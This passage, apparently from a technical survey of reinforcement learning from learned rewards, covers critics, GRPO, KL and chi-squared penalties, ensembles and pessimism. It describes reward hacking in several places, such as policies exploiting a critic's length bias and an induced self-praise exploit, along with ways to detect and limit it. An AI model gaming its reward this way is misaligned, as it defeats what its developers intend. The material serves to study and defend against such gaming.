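A better critic did not always produce a better policy. In trials with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate from ten to twenty times the policy's. The critic's explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat. They concluded that the problem lay in the tasks and the reward. If nearly every attempt at a hard task earns 0, a critic can predict the reward accurately without helping the policy improve. The main run instead rewarded the number of tests an attempt passed, so partial progress earned some reward.

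Explained variance can also be high when the critic is useless. Qi and colleagues found that it rapidly approached 1 in an unstable run whose targets used λ = 0.99. Those targets contained the critic's own earlier estimates, which the critic could easily reproduce even if they were wrong.

Suppose a critic's estimate rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 10,000 tokens, regardless of the text, and half the answers are right. Its explained variance is 1 − 0.333/0.25 = −0.33 when measured against the actual outcomes, but about 0.99 when measured against targets with λ = 0.95, because nearly every target is close to the critic's own estimate. Researchers who use explained variance should therefore compute it against full returns, even if the critic trains on other targets.

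### Keeping the critic's errors out of the policy

To find causes of instability, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly 100% on such a set, so a failure indicates a fault in the method. Standard PPO with λ = 1 collapsed. PPO normally limits the ratio by which a token's probability may change. Training became stable when they limited the absolute change instead. It became unstable again when they lowered λ to 0.99, so they used that setting to test further changes.

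One cause was that the critic's output had no limits. It predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1, although every reward was 0 or 1. They replaced its raw output z with

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

which always lies between the lowest and highest possible reward. A raw output of 10 becomes 0.97. The bound rules out value divergence, and in this test it also made the policy's training stable. With a learned reward, developers would first have to limit the reward model's output to a known range.

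Many PPO implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. Once the policy is nearly perfect, the remaining advantages are mostly noise. If their standard deviation is 0.01, rescaling multiplies them by 100, so the policy keeps changing by large amounts when its updates should be shrinking. Qi and colleagues therefore do not rescale the advantages.

Their critic can also read the reference answer or the grading criteria, which the policy never sees. This is allowed because the critic is only needed during training. On about 40,000 mathematics problems, access to the answer sped up learning and improved accuracy on new problems. On the small set, it caused earlier overfitting. When another language model scored responses against written criteria, showing those criteria to the critic improved its predictions but not the policy.

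### Training without a critic

GRPO avoids all these difficulties by having no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in response i the same advantage:

A_i = (R_i − average reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

If four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. There is no second large network to store and train.

Comparing responses within a group has its own drawbacks. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With 16 attempts per group, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails every attempt in 85% of groups. The comparison also has to wait for the slowest response, which causes long delays when agents work for hours. Yang and colleagues tried GRPO on their command-line tasks and measured the same 51.7% success rate after 10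 and 20 steps. Two checkpoints so early in training are weak evidence, but the problems Yang and colleagues describe would affect any task with long attempts.

GRPO also doesn't assign credit to each token separately, so a correct step in a failed solution gets the same negative advantage as the mistake. A critic could in principle tell them apart, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary critics do in *TPPO*. They estimated the true value at several points in a response by having the policy finish it many times from each point. The critic correctly predicted whether the value would rise or fall between points only 50.3% of the time early in training, and 45.9% later. In one solution, a false claim that x = 0 was the only answer lowered the chance of success by 0.99, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.04. A redesigned critic, which adds up a separate contribution from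 each token, raised accuracy to only 52.7% in a controlled comparison. Mathematics scores still rose by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models.

Methods that use a critic have nevertheless beaten strong methods that don't. With a 35-billion-parameter model, Shen and colleagues' method averaged 80.5 on seven benchmarks, while an improved version of GRPO averaged 76.4. About 1.5 points of that difference came from using the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty. With a 397-billion-parameter model and no such selection, their method averaged 87.3 on five benchmarks and the GRPO version averaged 85.1. It is unclear where these gains come from if critics are so poor at judging individual steps.

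The benefit of a critic is easier to explain when the model writes only one response per prompt, because there is no group average, but a critic can still predict that one prompt is harder than another. With a critic, Shen and colleagues scored 80.9 in this setting, while the better of two methods without one peaked at 70.4 and then declined. Qi and colleagues also matched or beat a group method that used 16 responses per prompt, with the same total number of responses. The additional network made each training step of Shen and colleagues take 27–40% longer. A group method is the simpler choice for short responses that take little compute to sample, but a carefully trained critic is probably worth the extra time for long agent tasks.

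None of this protects the policy from a bad reward model. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that value estimates resist reward hacking because a baseline does not change the objective on average. This is true of errors in the baseline, but errors in the reward do change the objective. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) illustrates the difference by freezing a critic and using its calibrated output as the only reward. When that reward was a continuous score, the policy first did better than ordinary PPO, then exploited the critic's length bias and lost the gain. Converting the corrected score to pass or fail prevented this.

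In GRPO the reward model's errors enter the advantage directly. Subtracting the group average cancels an error that raises every response's reward by the same amount, but not one that favours one response over another. Suppose four responses are all truly worth 0.50, but the reward model gives the longest one 0.54. The group average is 0.51 and the standard deviation about 0.017, so the longest response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If the reward model had given it 0.90, the advantages would be the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the error. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out this division, would give the longest response an advantage of 0.03 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. Small errors then have small effects, but training still pushes the policy towards longer responses.

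## Keeping the agent away from rewards the data do not support

Sometimes nobody can supply more labels, because the budget is spent or judging a state would require causing harm in it. The reward model then keeps its errors, and the designer can only discourage the agent from acting on them. In the corridor, this means keeping the robot out of cell 9 without knowing that the floor there is slippery.

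Designers can penalise the agent for moving outside the labelled data, lower the predicted reward there, or cap the reward. None of these measures distinguishes a false reward from a true one that nobody has checked, so they all discourage some good behaviour too.

### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

The usual penalty for language models grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. People mostly labelled responses from that model or a similar one, so a policy that stays close to it also stays close to the labelled data. For each prompt, training maximises the average, over the policy's own responses y, of

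r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

There is an exact formula for the best policy. Let Z be the average of e^(r(y)/β) over the reference policy's responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β ln Z + β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)]. With that in place of r(y), the quantity to maximise becomes

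β ln Z − β × average of ln[π(y)/π*(y)]

β ln Z does not depend on π. The remaining average is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference policy with every response reweighted by e^(r/β).

Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary response 99% of the time and an overrated one 1% of the time, and the reward model predicts rewards of 0 and 2 for them. The overrated response's share rises to 7% with β = 1, to 36% with β = 0.5, and to nearly 100% with β = 0.1.

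The formula also limits the coverage ratio, if the labelled responses came from the reference policy. Z is an average of e^(r/β), so it is at least e^(lowest reward/β), and therefore

π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ e^((highest reward − lowest reward)/β)

For rewards with a range of 2, the limit is e⁴, or about 55, at β = 0.5 and e²⁰, or about 500 million, at β = 0.1. By the coverage bound given earlier, an average error of 0.001 on the labelled data can then grow to at most 0.055 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 the bound is about 500,000, which is too large to be useful when rewards have a range of only 2.

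Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. A response that has become a million times more likely costs just 14β. They add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. If the penalty is β/2 times the average squared difference between the ratio and 1, taken over the reference policy's responses, the best policy has

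π(y)/π_ref(y) = 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β

or zero where this is negative. The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is never below the lowest reward, so the ratio is at most 1 + range/β.

| β | Largest ratio with the KL penalty | Largest ratio with the χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 21 |

Their algorithm, χPO, combines both penalties and fits the policy directly to comparisons, without a separate reward model. They prove that the amount of data it needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. Without such caution, the data have to cover every policy that training might choose. The drawback is that rare responses stay rare. With the χ² penalty alone and β = 0.1, a response with a probability of one in a million can reach at most 21 in a million, even if it is the best response.

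The KL penalty has a milder form of the same problem. If a good response starts at 1% probability and its reward is 1 higher than the rest, it reaches 90% only if β is below about 0.15. With that β, an overrated response with the same starting probability and reward would rise just as far.

### Moving the reference

A penalty weak enough to allow large improvements may also fail to preserve what the reference policy could already do. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best response. Ordinary policy gradient training, with exact gradients and a correct reward, raises the average reward throughout, but other above-average responses gain probability faster and make the best one exponentially rare. Training then stalls for an exponentially long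 time. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this, because it becomes strong only after the best response has become rare.

Their remedy is to reset the reference to the latest policy at intervals. Each round can then use a strong penalty, since the policy has to improve only a little before the next reset. They prove that, with resets, how much training several common algorithms need depends on how readily the starting model produces good responses.

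With a wrong reward, however, resets remove the long-run limit on the coverage ratio. Each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again, so k rounds have the same effect as one round with β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.5 allow a ratio of 500 million. Resets can still work well if the reward model stays accurate over that distance, and they helped in the summarisation experiment described earlier.

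Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the KL penalty slows training and sometimes brings no gain. Some recent models, they add, omit it when the reward comes from fixed rules. They propose penalising the squared size of the policy gradient instead. If a small change in the policy's weights changes the reward sharply, the policy is probably on a narrow peak in the reward, and true quality rarely changes that sharply. The penalty requires a second gradient at slightly shifted weights, so each update takes more computation.

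In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the new penalty worked better than a KL penalty. In one run, they trained a small model on school mathematics with another small language model as the judge. The gradient grew sharply just as the true score collapsed, and the new penalty prevented the collapse. But they do not show that the penalty keeps a policy away from broad regions where the reward is wrong. The corridor is such a region, because the predicted reward rises by 0.2 per cell in both the labelled and unlabelled cells.

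### Bounding the reward

The bound e^(range/β) holds only if the reward model's output is bounded. A network that extrapolates linearly has unbounded output, so a state far enough from the training data can outweigh any KL penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so it makes sense to fix the reward's scale before choosing β.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares each response with M reference responses to the same prompt and uses

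reward = (1/M) Σ 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so the new reward is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the response to a reference response. A response that scores 2 above its reference gets 0.88, one that scores 4 above gets 0.982, and one that scores 10 above gets almost exactly 1. Raising the score from 4 to 10 above the reference adds only 0.018 to the reward. The reward's range is now at most 1, so with β = 0.1 the coverage ratio cannot exceed about 22,000.

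Bounding the reward weakens the incentive to chase extreme scores, but it doesn't change which response to a prompt scores highest. It also gives the agent little incentive to improve a response that already scores well above its references, even when the improvement is real. Rescaling the rewards can undo the effect of bounding. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so if the other responses to a prompt all score the same, an overrated response keeps the same large advantage even when bounding has made the gap tiny. A designer who bounds the reward should therefore use a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

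### Fitting the reward model for the policy it will produce

If the final policy reweights responses by e^(r/β), errors on high-scoring responses matter much more than errors elsewhere. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simplified setting called a single-index model. The inputs are random vectors with many dimensions, and the true reward depends on only one hidden direction. A two-layer network must first find that direction, then learn how the reward varies along it.

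They show that a small average error on the reference policy's responses does not guarantee a good policy. Their bound on the true reward lost through errors in the reward model has the form

loss ≤ (2/β) × M × D × weighted error

Here M is the largest absolute value of the true reward, and D is a coverage factor that grows when the policy moves to regions where the fitting data had little weight. The error is a root mean square that gives more weight to high-reward examples. It ignores any constant added to all rewards, since this does not change the policy.

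This suggests weighting the examples during fitting as the policy will. An example with label y gets weight e^(y/β), so with β = 0.5 a label of 2 counts 55 times as much as a label of 0. The drawback is that the fit then depends mostly on fewer examples. If 100 of 10,000 examples have a label of 2 and the rest have 0, the weighted data are equivalent to about 770 equally weighted examples. With β = 0.25, they are equivalent to only about 107.

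Higuchi and colleagues therefore use two values of β. While the network is finding the hidden direction, β must stay above a threshold, or a few misleading high labels will dominate. This threshold does not increase with the number of input dimensions. Once the network has found the direction, a lower β is safe for the final fit and for the policy, though how low depends on the amount of data. With few data, a policy optimised less aggressively for the learned reward can earn more true reward.

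The weights can also come from an earlier reward model rather than the labels, which is closer to common practice but riskier. If the earlier model scores some narrow region too highly, the new fit concentrates there too. In the bound for this version, halving β can multiply one part of the error by 64 if the reward models depend on ten directions, not counting any change in D. These are worst-case bounds for an idealised network, so the advice to weight high-scoring examples still needs testing on real reward models.

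### Penalising disagreement

A designer can instead lower the reward wherever an ensemble of reward models disagrees. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common rules are special cases of one formula. They imagine an adversary who may shift belief towards the models with low scores, but pays a KL cost for doing so. The reward that remains is

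r̃ = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β) over the ensemble)

When β is very large, this is the ensemble's mean. When β is close to zero, it is the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β). Suppose eight of ten models give a response 1 and the other two give it −1:

| Rule | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean minus σ²/(2β) | −0.11 | −2.96 |
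| Exact formula | −0.23 | −0.84 |
| Lowest score | −1 | −1 |

The variance rule fails when the models' scores are split and β is small, since it gives −2.96, far below any model's score. Using the lowest score discards the other nine models' predictions, while the mean applies no penalty for the disagreement of the two outlying models. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as a default because small ensembles cannot support a more refined rule. Even the variance is a rough estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

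All these rules depend on disagreement, which is absent when the models share an error. In the corridor, five networks that continue the same line all give cell 9 a reward of 1.8, so the penalty is zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own. For J models,

variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

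expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding reward models to an ensemble reduces only the errors that differ between models, and disagreement measures only those errors. Detecting an error that all the models share requires evidence beyond their scores. For example, if five models each give a score of 1.8, the true reward could be 1.8 with no error, or −1 with a shared error of 2.8.

Models trained on similar data share many errors. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, J models are worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Afrin and Shihab found that four real reward models were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, a hundred models would be worth only 1.8. The estimate of 1.5 may be somewhat too low, because they measured errors against another learned model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

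In the earlier example of a hundred worthless states, the highest false reward averaged 0.75. Averaging four models that are only as useful as 1.5 independent ones would reduce it to 0.61, while averaging four independent models would reduce it to 0.38. Haphazard errors helped the five-network average work so well in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid.

Afrin and Shihab also compared the rules on 120 school mathematics problems. A weak language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer to 12 problems, while choosing by the lowest score or with the uncertainty penalty gave 13 each. The best single model gave 9. The differences between the ensemble rules are far too small to favour any of them. Averaging did reduce how much the chosen answer's score overstated its quality, so the evidence for using several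 models is stronger than the evidence for any particular penalty. Afrin and Shihab also cite earlier work in which ensembles helped more when their members differed before reward-model training.

### Limits based on density

A density limit depends on how common a state is in the data, regardless of the networks' predictions. Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022), in *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience*, used one in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm had to open a microwave. They learned a value estimate V from recordings that did not include the robot's actions, then trained an agent with an extra reward of V(s′) − V(s) for each move from state s to state s′. Without discounting, these extra rewards add up to V at the end of the episode minus V at the start, so the arm is rewarded for ending in any state with a falsely high value.

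Without a limit, every method they compared did poorly at the task. They then fitted a simple density model, a mixture of two normal distributions, to the positions of the robot's hand in the recordings. Wherever that model gave a position less than 1% probability, they set V to zero. With this change, the agents solved the task consistently.

Changing the form of the value network worked too. The network computed a list of features φ(s), and the value was

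V(s) = 1 − ‖φ(s)‖

where ‖φ(s)‖ is the length of the list as a vector. The value is high only if all the features are close to zero. The network learns to make them so for good states in the data, and an unfamiliar state is likely to produce arbitrary features and hence a low value. This needs no density model, but it suits only tasks with a single kind of success to recognise. The evidence is one task with five random seeds, and the agent maximised a learned value instead of a learned reward, though the remedy should carry over.

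In the corridor, a density limit that gave every unlabelled cell a reward of 0 would keep the robot in cell 4, away from the slippery floor but also away from cell 5, the best cell. The choice of what to measure also matters. The kitchen model used only the hand's position, so a bizarre state of the microwave door would pass as long as the hand was somewhere familiar.

Density is harder to estimate for text, where almost every long response is unique. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead compares the reward model's internal features for a response with its features for the starting model's responses. It penalises deviations more heavily in directions where the starting model's responses vary little. A deviation of 3 counts as 6 along a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5, but as 1 along a feature with a standard deviation of 3. This approximates a pessimistic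 reward, because the data provide the least evidence about the reward in directions they barely cover. The penalty would miss a new kind of response if the reward model's features did not distinguish it from the old ones.

### A robot that cannot see all its rewards

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested the benefits of extrapolation and the effect of caution. In their environments, the agent always earns a reward but observes it only when a monitor, such as a person or a sensor, is watching.

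A robot waters plants on a 10-by-10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant. It loses 1 for watering a wet plant and 0.2 for watering the floor. Plants dry out again at random, and each episode lasts 100 steps. The researchers fit a reward model to the observed rewards and train a deep Q-network on its predictions.

In one version, the robot could ask to see its reward for a penalty of 0.2 per step. With a reward model, it learned the task, soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible return. An agent that treated every unseen reward as zero asked all the time. Another, which discarded the steps without an observed reward, kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

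In the half-room version, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. No method that stores a separate reward for each state could solve this, because the observed rewards don't rule out that watering plants on the right is harmful. The network predicted rewards as if plants were alike everywhere, which they were. Its squared error in the unmonitored half was 1.004 times that in the monitored half, and the robot watered the plants in both halves properly.

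The same assumption failed when the researchers added cacti to the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw this penalty. It watered cacti about as often as plants, although the two looked different in its input. The error on cacti stayed high throughout training. The ratio of the errors was now about two billion, but that figure is not very meaningful because its denominator, the error on the monitored half, had fallen almost to zero.

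The last version, a botanical garden, tested caution. The monitored half now contained both plants and cacti, so the reward model could learn that the kind of plant matters. The unmonitored half also contained kinds the robot had never seen. The researchers trained 500 reward models from different random weights. In each of 50 rounds, they drew N = 10 models and averaged the k lowest predictions, then averaged the results over the rounds. If six models predict 1 for watering a strange plant and four predict −1, the mean of all ten is 0.2 and the robot waters it. With k = 5, the mean of the lowest five is −0.6 and the robot leaves the plant unwatered.

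Ordinary plants have the three-digit code 1-1-0, and cacti have 0-1-1. The table gives the number of waterings per episode with a single reward model, and the factor by which caution changed that number.

| Kind of plant | Single model | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| New, 1-0-0 | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
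| New, 1-1-1 | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| New, 0-1-0 | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |
| New, 0-0-1 and 1-0-1 | 0 | No change | No change |

The robot with a single model watered the 1-0-0 plants more often than the ordinary plants in the monitored half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the network treated them as a kind of super-plant because their code is the opposite of the cactus code. With caution, the robot watered them 0.8 times per episode instead of about four, and watered ordinary plants more than before.

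Pessimism does not account for all of the improvement, and much of it may come from averaging. A policy trained on the mean of all ten models, with no pessimism, also watered new plants less than the single-model policy did. Going from the worst five to the worst one changed little, except for the 1-1-1 plants. The experiment shows that the robot became more reluctant to water where it had no evidence, but not that avoiding the new plants was right.

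The cactus world is probably a harder case for this method. Robots there watered cacti at a high rate on average over ten separately trained runs, which suggests that most of the reward models had the same error. An ensemble of them would have disagreed little, so the penalty for disagreement would have been small. In the garden, the networks had at least learned from the data that some kinds of plant should stay dry.

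The 500 models took 83 GPU-hours to train, compared with about three hours for an agent in the simpler worlds. Training that many models is practical for small networks on a grid, but not for large language models.

### Conservative values and constrained policies

Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem with the critic, because its value estimates for actions missing from the recorded data cannot be checked. The usual solution is pessimism, which means choosing the policy that performs best under the lowest values consistent with the data.

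One form of pessimism lowers the value estimates. In *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a method for agents that learn from stored experience, the score for ranking actions is the mean of two critics minus a multiple of their disagreement:

score = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − λ|Q₁ − Q₂|

Suppose the critics give a familiar action 10.0 and 10.2, and an unfamiliar one 14 and 8. The means are 10.1 and 11, so the unfamiliar action looks better. But with λ = 0.5 the scores are 10 and 8, so the agent prefers the familiar one. Both critics can be wrong in the same way, so Zou and colleagues' test for discarding an action assumes a minimum amount of uncertainty even when the critics agree. CQL, the offline algorithm mentioned earlier, adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data, which requires no measure of disagreement.

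The other form restricts the policy. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) takes the maximum in the critic's target only over actions that are reasonably likely in the data. Chang and colleagues compared it with ordinary Q-learning on recordings of a maze. They measured how closely each method's ranking of the states matched a reference ranking, with 1 being a perfect match. With the true actions, BCQ scored 0.99 and ordinary Q-learning 0.77. With actions inferred from the recordings, the scores were 0.93 and 0.81. The reference came from BCQ, so the comparison favours that method. A constrained agent can't do much better than the behaviour it has seen, as with the simulated ant that never got out of its maze.

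These methods guard against errors in the critic, and they help with a wrong reward only while the agent lacks experience of the overrated states. If the recordings end at cell 4, a conservative critic gives a low value to moves beyond it, and the robot does not go there. But if the robot can go to cell 9 and train on that experience, both critics soon converge on the false value of 180, and the penalty disappears even though the reward is still wrong. An agent that keeps acting during training therefore needs a penalty on the reward itself.

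### When caution is worth the lost exploration

The main objection to these methods is that a cautious agent never learns whether unfamiliar actions are better. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that too much pessimism suppresses exploration. Suppose a familiar action is worth 1 and a new one is worth 2, but uncertainty about the new one brings a penalty of 1.2. The new action then scores 0.8, so the agent never tries it and the uncertainty about it never shrinks.

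Gao and colleagues instead subtract a random penalty, |ε| times the estimated spread σ, with a new random ε each time. If ε has a standard deviation of 1 and σ is 1.5, the penalty still averages 1.2, but it is below 1 about half the time. An agent that always picked the action with the highest current score would then try the new action in about half its choices. They train a policy network on many such draws, which partly average out, so the gain in exploration is probably smaller.

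This objection is strongest when the agent receives the true reward on visiting a new state. When the reward is learned and the model will get no more labels, the agent can learn from a visit how the environment behaves, but not whether the state is good. The robot could spend a thousand steps in cell 9 and its reward model would still predict 1.8. Caution then doesn't stop the agent from learning about the reward, though it may stop it from reaching a good outcome. A robot that refused to water anything in the unmonitored half of the room would have given up half its plants for no reason.

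Whether the agent should forgo rewards that the data do not support depends on how likely the extrapolation is to be right and on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose the corridor robot can take the lift from cell 4 to cell 9. Staying in cell 4 is worth 80. Moving to cell 9 for good is worth 180 if the trend continues and −100 if the floor is slippery. Moving has the higher expected value only if the chance that the trend continues is above 64%. If the danger in cell 9 is instead an open shaft, worth −1,000, the chance must be above 92%.

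The answer changes if a person labels cell 9 after one step and the robot can return. A mistake then loses about 1.8, the difference between one step in cell 4 and one in cell 9, while success gains 100, so the trip is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 2%. Strong penalties therefore make sense when the reward model is frozen or the agent's actions cannot be undone. They are mostly wasteful in a simulator where labels are available on demand.

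When people can still provide some labels, a designer can raise the reward of uncertain responses as well as lower it. Hahami and colleagues derive a matching optimistic formula, which is μ + σ²/(2β) for normally distributed scores. A program can use this formula to choose drafts or simulated states for people to label, while the agent that acts in the world trains on the pessimistic version.

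## Checking the reward model and the training run

The safeguards described so far rest on guesses about which states the labels cover, how many errors the ensemble's members share and how strong a penalty should be. Developers can test these guesses before, during and after the agent's training. The early checks take little compute but cover few of the states that the trained agent will visit. The later checks cover more, but the last one requires an extra training run.

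### Before training: labels from better policies

The usual test is to hold out some of the first training data and measure how often the reward model agrees with the held-out labels. This detects a model that has fitted badly or memorised its examples, but it doesn't detect extrapolation error, which in the corridor appears only from cell 6 onwards.

Some test labels should therefore come from behaviour that the agent has not learned yet. Demonstrations or a stronger language model's responses can supply it. In a simulator, a developer can also train an agent briefly on the draft reward model, label the states it reached and discard the agent. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains why public benchmarks should be used with caution. During training, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, and a benchmark may contain neither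 those prompts nor those responses.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy was 72.3% on familiar prompts and responses. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when the experimenters translated the prompts, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words of the responses with random ones. The loss could be larger during reinforcement learning, because training favours changes that raise the policy's score, whereas these replacements were random.

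A developer can imitate that search in advance. The starting model writes 64 responses to each test prompt, the reward model picks its favourite, and people compare the favourite with a random response to the same prompt. If the favourites win less often than the reward model predicts, training will probably exploit the same errors. Afrin and Shihab bound how far the score of the best of K responses overstates its quality on average. For errors that average zero on each prompt and are roughly normal with standard deviation σ,

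overstatement ≤ σ√(2 ln K)

With σ = 0.3, the limit is 0.87 for 64 responses and 1.12 for 1,000. The test is limited, though, because picking from 64 responses can make a response at most 64 times as likely as before, and a long training run can increase its probability by much more.

A check of the reward model has to compare its scores for answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one. Its scores follow quality across questions, but the agent can't use them to choose between answers to the same question. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit of 5,000 prompts in which a judge's overall correlation with the labels badly overstated how useful the judge was for choosing among four responses.

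Even with the right test data, accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well training will go. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later, more accurate version of the same judge, though another learned model rated the policies. One reason is that accuracy ignores the distance between scores. If two equally likely responses score 0.51 and 0.50, a plain policy gradient gives the better one a push of 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 give it a push of 0.15, 60 times as much. A reward model that makes more ranking mistakes but separates responses clearly can therefore train a policy faster.

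Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that weight each mistake by the harm it would do in policy gradient training. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. I would use any such score to reject a bad reward model, not to choose between two good ones.

### Comparing reward functions on impossible moves

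In a test environment, a developer can compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Plain correlation is misleading because of potential shaping. EPIC, the distance that McKinney and colleagues used on their grid, first removes the shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are two states drawn independently from the data. The averages cancel the potential Φ exactly. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two corrected reward functions. The distance is 0 when they are perfectly correlated and 0.71 when they are uncorrelated.

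The formula's weakness is that it draws S and S′ independently, so it needs rewards for impossible moves, such as the robot going from the door to the far wall in a single step. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward is likely to be arbitrarily wrong for such moves, since nothing in its training data resembles them. These errors distort the averages used in the comparison, although they could never mislead the robot, which cannot make those moves.

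Their alternative, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment's physics, so it mostly uses moves that are possible. They tested both distances on a simulated arm that reaches for a target:

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from the true reward | DARD distance | Return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Correct on possible moves, noise on impossible ones | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
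| Network fitted to reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Network fitted to comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

By EPIC distance, the harmless reward in the second row was the furthest from the true reward. The network fitted to comparisons was slightly closer than the one fitted to values, though its policy earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two networks correctly, but their distances, 0.050 and 0.064, were close despite the large difference in returns, so the DARD distance doesn't predict how much return a policy will lose.

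DARD still uses some impossible moves. One of its terms pairs a state reachable from s with a state reachable from s′, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that moves between such states are often impossible. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, because noise in the reward model then outweighs the differences between them. Outside test environments, either distance can show only that two reward models disagree.

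### During training: fresh labels first

The most direct signal during training is the return gap on a small, freshly labelled sample of the current policy's behaviour. Rewards from a model fitted to comparisons have no natural zero, so win rates are easier to check than returns. Suppose the model predicts that the current policy's responses beat the starting model's 80% of the time, but people prefer them in only 60 of 100 comparisons. The gap of 20 percentage points is too large to be explained by chance, since its standard error is about 5 points.

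*Calibrated Decision Rewards* gives an example of a healthy run. The paper calibrated a judge on answers from four other language models and then froze the judge. On the policy's answers, which changed during training, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a conventional judge built on the same model.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced an unhealthy run in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on a clean judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. At every step, they measured the gap between this combined score and the clean judge's score. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both the gap and the share of high-scoring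 responses with the feature passed set thresholds.

Hacking appeared in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In five of the six, use of the feature then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps, so a check every 200 steps could easily come too late. Hacking began sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. On the instruction-following data, it began at step 116 for favoured words, which correlated with success from the beginning, and at step 478 for self-praise, which correlated with failure. A developer who suspects a particular feature can measure this correlation in the first few dozen steps.

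Random samples can miss rare exploits. If 1% of responses contain an exploit, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. It also helps to label some of the highest-scoring responses, but as a separate sample, because the highest scores overstate quality even when training is going well.

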